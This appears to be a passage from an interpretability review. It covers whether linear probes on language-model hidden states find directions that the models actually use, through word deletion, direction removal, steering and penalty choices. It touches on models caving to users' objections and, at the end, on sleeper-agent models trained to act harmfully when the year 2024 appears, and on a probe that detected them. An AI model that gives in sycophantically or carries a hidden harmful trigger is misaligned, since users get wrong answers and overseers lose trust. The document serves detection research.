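The probe for correct answers seems to beat always guessing the more common label by 12 points, but most of that lead disappears when the comparison accounts for the question. The probe for refusals keeps a clearer advantage. To find out what it detects, Kazei scored the vocabulary along the probe's direction. The ten highest-scoring tokens were all versions of "as", and this model's refusals nearly always begin with words like "As of my knowledge cutoff". The probe seems to detect how the answer will start, a narrower property than recognising that a fact is unknown.

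The contrast between the two tasks is less certain than it looks because Qwen3 1.7B graded its own answers. When a stricter grader labeled them, the probe's lead over the classifier trained on the question's words fell from 7.7 to 3.9 points for refusals and rose from 6.0 to 9.8 points for correct answers.

The result also depends on the model. On two other question sets, the correctness probe for Llama 3.2 3B beat the best classifier on the question by 25 and 21 points, while the probe for Qwen3 1.7B beat it by 4 and 10. Kazei also tested each model's probe on question sets it had not been trained on. Llama's probe kept 81% of its lead over always guessing the more common label, while the Qwen and Gemma 2 2B probes lost their entire lead. Llama's hidden states therefore contain a fairly general sign of whether an answer will be right.

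Even this doesn't prove that the signal reflects Llama's own knowledge. The rival classifiers were simple, and a stronger one might predict Llama's mistakes more accurately from the question. A stricter baseline would train a probe on another model's hidden states to predict whether Llama will be right. If that probe did as well as the one trained on Llama's hidden states, both would probably be measuring how hard the question is.

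### Deleting words

Buckmann and Hill checked their financial news probe, which used the first ten principal components, by deleting words from a sentence one at a time. After each deletion, they ran the language model again and recorded how much the probe's score for a class fell. They considered a word important if removing it changed the score a lot. They chose this method partly because a language model's own account of its decisions is unreliable.

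The explanations were stable. Buckmann and Hill rescaled the scores to a standard deviation of 1 within each sentence and compared probes trained on different random samples. Even with 30 training sentences, the differences between probes were small relative to the scores of the important words, and the average scores were close to those from probes trained on 200 sentences.

The two authors marked the positive and negative words in 30 sentences to check whether the explanations made sense. The rank correlation between the probe's scores and the first author's marks was 0.31. Deleting whole phrases instead of single words raised the correlation to 0.66 but made the explanations somewhat less stable.

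The rank correlation for words may understate how well the probe tracks sentiment. Deleting one word often leaves an ungrammatical sentence, which can change the hidden state for reasons unrelated to sentiment. Most words in these sentences are also neutral, and random differences among their scores lower the correlation even if the important words stand out. The figure for phrases is also hard to interpret, because some deletions left phrases with no clear sentiment or a different topic, which Buckmann and Hill acknowledge made them difficult to label.

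This agreement is modestly reassuring, because a probe that relied mainly on punctuation or formatting would probably agree less well with a human reader. But the check covers only 30 sentences from one of the 17 datasets, and the authors annotated them themselves. The stability of the explanations adds little reassurance, because a probe that depends on a shortcut can give equally stable ones.

Word deletion also can't distinguish a probe that responds to bad news from one that responds to the word "fell". In "Net sales fell by 5%", "fell" would be important to both probes and to a human reader. Sentences such as "Costs fell by 5%" would be a better test, because a fall in costs is good news.

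## Does the model itself use what the probe reads?

A model sometimes uses the information a probe reads, but the probe's accuracy can't show whether it does. To test this, researchers change the hidden state along the probe's direction and check whether the model's output changes as expected. In some tests it did, but in others the output didn't change, even though the direction decoded the property accurately. Buckmann and Hill did not run such tests on their few-shot classifiers, so we can only infer what the results would be.

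### Why a decodable property may go unused

A hidden state contains more information than the next answer requires. Some of it is left over from earlier processing, as *Understanding AI from the Inside* points out, and later layers may not use it.

Other properties are by-products of training. In *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020) trained small networks, of an older type than today's language models, to judge whether one sentence follows from another. In one version of the training data, every sentence was in the past tense, so tense could not help with the task. In a second version every subject was singular, and in a third every direct object was singular. The researchers then probed the networks' sentence vectors for the property that had never varied. The table gives the probes' accuracy (%) for one type of network, where guessing would give 50%.

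| Property | Ordinary training data | Training data in which the property never varied |
|---|---|---|
| Tense | 82.9 | 82.8 |
| Singular or plural subject | 79.5 | 78.8 |
| Singular or plural object | 76.1 | 75.5 |

Much of this information came from word vectors pretrained on other text. When the networks learned their word vectors from scratch, accuracy on tense fell to about 63%, but it was still almost the same whether or not tense had varied in training.

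Hidden states can encode even random noise. Ravichander and colleagues had networks decide whether two strings of letters began with the same letter, and inserted a "c" at a random place in half the strings. The "c" was irrelevant to the task, yet a probe could detect it with accuracy far above chance. The probe did worse on networks with shorter hidden states, which seem to have less room for irrelevant details.

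These probes were small neural networks, so linear probes might have scored lower. But a language model probably has many more by-products than the probed models did, because it is trained on many kinds of text.

As Belinkov explains in the standard statement of the problem, researchers train the probe after the model, without using the model's own output. High probe accuracy therefore shows that the hidden state is correlated with the property being probed, but not that the property affects the model's predictions.

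### Removing a direction

The most direct test is to remove the probe's direction from the hidden state and let the model continue from there. With *a* for the probe's weights, as before, the new state is

*h*′ = *h* − (*a*·*h* / ‖*a*‖²) *a*

For example, if *h* is (3, 1) and *a* is (1, 1), then *a*·*h* is 4 and ‖*a*‖² is 2. Subtracting 2 × (1, 1) leaves (1, −1), whose dot product with *a* is zero. After this step, the probe gives every text the same score, but a new probe may still find the property along another direction.

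Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020), in *Amnesic Probing*, therefore repeated the step. They trained a probe, removed its directions, trained another on what was left, and continued until the latest probe did hardly better than always choosing the most common label. They applied this to BERT's last hidden states and measured how often BERT still predicted the right word. As a control, they removed the same number of random directions. Before any removal, BERT was right 94% of the time. (In this test BERT could see the word it had to predict.)

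| Property | Probe accuracy | Always the most common label | Directions removed | Word prediction after removal | Word prediction after random removal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grammatical relation | 76% | 11% | 738 | 7% | 12% |
| Part of speech, 45 types | 90% | 13% | 585 | 12% | 56% |
| Part of speech, 12 types | 92% | 32% | 264 | 62% | 90% |
| Named entity | 94% | 86% | 133 | 83% | 93% |
| Start of a phrase | 85% | 59% | 36 | 94% | 94% |
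| End of a phrase | 83% | 59% | 22 | 94% | 94% |

BERT's predictions depend on part-of-speech information, since removing it from the model's representations does far more damage than removing random directions. Phrase boundaries are also easy to decode, but removing them does no harm when the word to be predicted is visible, and lowers accuracy by only about one percentage point when it is hidden.

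The result for grammatical relations is weak evidence about whether BERT uses them. BERT's hidden states have only 768 dimensions, and removing any 738 of them leaves almost nothing to predict from. To check whether the procedure had removed other information too, Elazar and colleagues gave the correct labels back to BERT and retrained its output step. Accuracy recovered fully for parts of speech sorted into 12 types and almost fully, to 93%, for those sorted into 45. It recovered only to 74% for grammatical relations, so the procedure had also removed other information.

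A null result is also evidence only about the tested layer and the layers after it. Elazar and colleagues suggest that BERT may use phrase boundaries in earlier layers and no longer need them at the end.

For a few-shot probe on the final layer, PLR-E's extra evidence comes from directions that affect neither the "Yes" logit nor the "No" logit, so the model does not use that evidence at this layer to choose between the two answers. The evidence can still affect the scores of other tokens, and earlier layers may have used the same property to compute the answer.

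### Adding or swapping a value

Steering adds the direction instead of removing it:

*h*′ = *h* + β*a*/‖*a*‖

The number β sets how far the state moves. A positive β should push the model's answers towards the first class and a negative β towards the second. This prediction is more specific than the one for removal, which is only that something should change. The control is to add a random vector of the same length.

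A related test replaces the hidden state's component along the probe's direction with the value from a second text, then checks whether the model's answer moves towards the answer for the second text. The new value comes from a real text, whereas steering with a large β can produce states that no text would.

Changing a property in the hidden state to its opposite value seems to work better than removing it. In *How Reliable are Causal Probing Interventions?*, Canby, Davies and colleagues (2024) compared the two methods on BERT with sentences such as "the boy with the keys ___ the door", where BERT must choose between "lock" and "locks". They altered how the hidden state marks the subject's number (singular or plural). They then used separate probes, trained on other sentences, to check whether the change had worked and whether it had disturbed another property, the number of the noun just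 before the blank.

Each method received a score from 0 to 1 for how completely it changed the target property. After a perfect removal, the checking probe should give singular and plural a 50% probability each. The standard removal method scored only 0.33, which corresponds to the checking probe still giving one of the two a probability of about 83%. A method that used the same probes to push the state to the opposite value scored 1.00 and affected the other noun only slightly more than the removal method did.

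The low score for removal may partly reflect errors by the checking probes. Every ordinary sentence has a singular or plural subject, so these probes were never trained on a state without grammatical number, and Canby and colleagues acknowledge that the probes' predictions on such states may be unreliable.

After most versions of the push, BERT chose the wrong verb form almost every time, compared with under 2% of the time before. BERT therefore uses the probe's direction in the final layer to match verbs to subjects.

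### What these tests can miss

If the model has a second copy of the property elsewhere, removing one copy may not change its behaviour, so *Understanding AI from the Inside* warns that unchanged behaviour doesn't prove the information is unused. *Emergent Vision-Shaped Thinking in Text-Only Reasoning through Multimodal Training* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) found signs of such copies in Emu3, a model trained on both text and images. Removing a direction from its early layers hurt almost the same tasks, by almost the same relative amounts, as removing one from its late layers.

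The opposite mistake is to treat general damage to the model as evidence that it uses the removed direction. Removing a direction along which the hidden states vary a lot changes them more than removing one along which they vary little. Hidden states usually vary little along a random direction, so removing one can be too weak a control. A stricter control removes as much of the hidden state as removing the probe's direction does.

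Zhang and colleagues used both controls on Chameleon-7B, another model trained on text and images. They used the difference between the average text vector and the average image vector as their direction, without training a probe. Removing it at one early layer lowered accuracy on written navigation puzzles by 27.6 points but raised accuracy on logical expressions by 5.6. The damage was specific to this direction and to one kind of task. None of 101 random directions matched the effect, and directions that removed equally large parts of the state did not selectively lower accuracy on the puzzles.

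The tests were less conclusive in BAGEL and Janus-Pro, which use separate routes to understand and generate images. A probe could read spatial information from the understanding route, but removing directions there hurt performance on all kinds of tasks. Zhang and colleagues conclude that the decodable information does not drive the models' spatial answers. But the broad damage could also hide an effect specific to spatial tasks, so the test doesn't settle whether the models use that information.

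Removing one property can also remove others correlated with it. If formal texts in the training data are mostly negative, a sentiment probe's direction may include formality, and changing that direction could affect the output solely by changing formality.

### Taking a truth probe apart

A probe's direction can combine many features, and the model may use only some of them. In *Decodability is Not Causality*, Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026) examined this with a probe for whether a statement is true. They gave Gemma 2 9B factual statements and told it to answer "True" or "False" incorrectly. The probe separated true from false statements with an AUC of 0.98 on the hidden states from layer 20.

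They used a sparse autoencoder to split each hidden state into 16,384 possible features. They ranked the features once by how closely each one's direction matched the probe's, and again by how sensitive the model's answer was to small changes in each one. The top 100 features in the two rankings had only 12 in common, compared with fewer than one expected by chance.

Next, Tiwari and colleagues removed groups of features and counted how often the answer flipped. Removing 16 features near the top of both rankings flipped 13% of answers, and removing 54 flipped 27%. Removing features that ranked high only for the probe flipped 6%, and removing random features flipped 1%. The gap between the shared and probe-only features was smaller when they ranked the features on half the statements and tested them on the other half. In that test, removing the shared features flipped 12% of answers and removing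 the probe-only ones flipped 8.5%.

Removing the probe's whole direction flipped 18% of answers, so the model does partly use what the probe found, although the paper's title suggests that it doesn't. The attempt to identify the important features from the probe's weights alone failed. Those weights show how much a feature would add to the probe's score if it were active, but not how active it is. When Tiwari and colleagues chose 16 features by their actual contribution to the score, which depends on both weight and activity, removing them flipped 17.6% of answers, nearly as many as removing the whole direction.

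It is also unclear what the shared features represent. In a test on 800 statements, removing them changed 86 answers from "True" to "False" and four from "False" to "True". Features that represent whether a statement is true could have this effect, but so could features that make the model more likely to answer "True" whatever the statement. The experiment covered one model and one layer, so the 12% overlap may not be typical.

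### What the penalty does to the direction

How researchers train a probe can affect whether it passes these tests. In *Pretty Linear Liars*, Emneby, Yocum and Allen (2026) trained probes on Llama 2 7B to predict a person's year of birth, using 8,000 names. The prompt gave the name followed by "was born in 19", so the model's next token showed the decade. They swapped two people's values along the probe's direction and checked whether the model's answer changed to the other person's decade.

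They compared a regression without a penalty, ridge regressions with penalties of different strengths, and a direction trained directly on swap results. They picked the ridge probe that did best in the swaps. The table gives squared errors. Always guessing the average year would give a prediction error of 1, and leaving the state unchanged would give a swap error of 13.7.

| Direction | Error of the probe's prediction | Error after the swap | Variance along the direction |
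|---|---|---|---|
| No penalty | 0.07 | 13.7 | 0.02 |
| Ridge penalty | 0.25 | 7.1 | 3.8 |
| Trained on the swaps | 0.69 | 6.4 | 8.3 |

The probe without a penalty fits the birth years best, but swapping along its direction has no effect. The ridge probe roughly halves the error after the swap, despite its worse fit, and comes close to the direction trained for that purpose. So Llama 2 does use a direction for birth year, and a suitable ridge probe can find something near it, though the swap is far from fully controlling the answer.

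The formula for the probe's weights explains the difference. Along any principal component of the hidden states, the weight is

covariance with the target / (variance + λ/*n*)

where *n* is the number of training examples. Take a component that has nothing to do with birth years and a standard deviation of only 0.001. Among 8,000 people, its covariance with birth year will typically be about 0.000011 by chance. Without a penalty, the probe divides this by a variance of 0.000001 and gives the component a weight of 11. With the penalty that did best here, λ = 10,000, the weight is about 0.000009. A probe without a penalty therefore ends up pointing mainly along directions in which the states barely vary. Swapping values along such a direction hardly moves the state, so it can hardly change the answer.

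Testing on new people would have shown that this probe was flawed, because its error rose to 0.38, compared with 0.28 for the ridge probe. But that test is not always enough. In a similar experiment, Emneby and colleagues used a tiny transformer trained on sequences from a known random process. The probe without a penalty was about ten times as accurate as the ridge probe on new data, yet it still had almost no effect on the output.

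More penalty isn't always better. In both experiments, the effect on the output grew with the penalty up to a point and then shrank.

### What this means for few-shot classifiers

Buckmann and Hill got the best accuracy from the weakest penalty they tried. Emneby and colleagues' results raise the possibility that such a probe points partly along directions the model does not use. Several differences make this uncertain:

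- Buckmann and Hill's weakest penalty was still above zero, and the two studies' values of λ are not on the same scale.
- The theory covers regression on a continuous number, while text classifiers mostly use logistic regression.
- With a ridge penalty, 100 training texts limit the probe to at most 100 of the 4,096 dimensions. The probe on birth years could use all of them, including those with almost no variation.

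Tiwari and colleagues offer more direct evidence about logistic regression. They trained logistic regression probes on the same true and false statements with no penalty and with three penalties of increasing strength. Accuracy on the training data stayed between 98% and 100%, but the features with the largest weights changed. About 23 of the unpenalized probe's top 30 features remained in the top 30 with the weakest penalty, 18 with the next and only 4 with the strongest.

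Many directions can therefore classify the same texts about equally well, so accuracy does little to help choose between them. A setting that maximises accuracy may suit a classifier but be wrong for finding out what the model uses. The weights of a few-shot probe are a poor guide to how the model works until someone has tested them.

To test a few-shot probe properly, one would train it with several penalties and several random samples of texts, then steer the model along each resulting direction at a layer before the last. If the model's own "Yes" and "No" answers on new texts shifted as predicted, and much less with control directions, the probe would have found something the model uses.

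### Significant but weak directions

A direction can also separate two classes better than chance and still have no detectable effect. Language models often switch to a wrong answer when a user objects to a correct one. In *A Capitulation Direction Emerges With Scale and Is Causally Load-Bearing*, Aamir and Bin Adil (2026) looked for a direction that distinguishes these cases from those in which the model kept its correct answer to the same question. They took the difference between the two groups' average hidden states and tested it on questions they had left out.

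They then removed the direction at every layer in three models. The table shows how well the direction separated the cases, the AUC needed for statistical significance, and how removing the direction changed the share of correct answers that the model reversed.

| Model | AUC | Needed for significance | Reversals before removal | Change in points (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 1.5B | 0.63 | 0.58 | 24.0% | −2.1 (−5.9 to +2.1) |
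| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.71 | 0.60 | 21.2% | +1.4 (−2.0 to +4.8) |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 0.78 | 0.57 | 17.8% | −4.8 (−8.3 to −1.2) |

All three directions were statistically significant, but only the strongest had a clear effect. Removing it from Qwen 2.5 7B prevented about a quarter of the reversals. Aamir and Bin Adil conclude that how well a direction separates the cases, not its statistical significance, predicts whether the model uses it.

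Three models are too few to establish such a rule. The interval for the 1.5B model also includes a drop of 4.8 points, so the effect there could be as large as in the 7B model. The interval for Llama rules out an effect that large. The researchers used the weak direction in the 1.5B model as their control, but removing a random direction from the 7B model would have been a closer comparison. They did not try steering, which should make the 7B model give in more often if the direction works as they think.

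An AUC of 0.78 is also lower than the truth probe's 0.98 and the tiny transformer probe's near-perfect fit. Low accuracy makes it less likely that removing the probe's direction will have much effect, though even a highly accurate probe may find a direction the model doesn't use.

### A classifier doesn't need to know

None of this affects a probe's usefulness for sorting texts, which depends only on whether it labels new texts correctly. Ravichander and colleagues make a similar point about systems built on a model's hidden states, for which the information in the states matters, regardless of how it got there.

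Whether the model uses the direction a probe finds matters when someone wants to change or explain the model's behaviour. Removing a direction that the model doesn't use won't make the model more honest or less likely to give in to a user.

Even in safety work, a detector can succeed by reading a direction that plays no part in the behaviour it detects. *Understanding AI from the Inside* describes a 2024 experiment on models that researchers had trained to behave harmfully when the prompt gave the year as 2024. The detector's direction came from simple pairs of examples, such as the question "Are you doing something dangerous?" answered with yes and with no. The detector identified the harmful cases with an AUC above 0.99, although its training examples contained neither the trigger nor the harmful behaviour. The experimenters explained that the hidden states for harmful and harmless cases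 lay so far apart that many directions could separate them.
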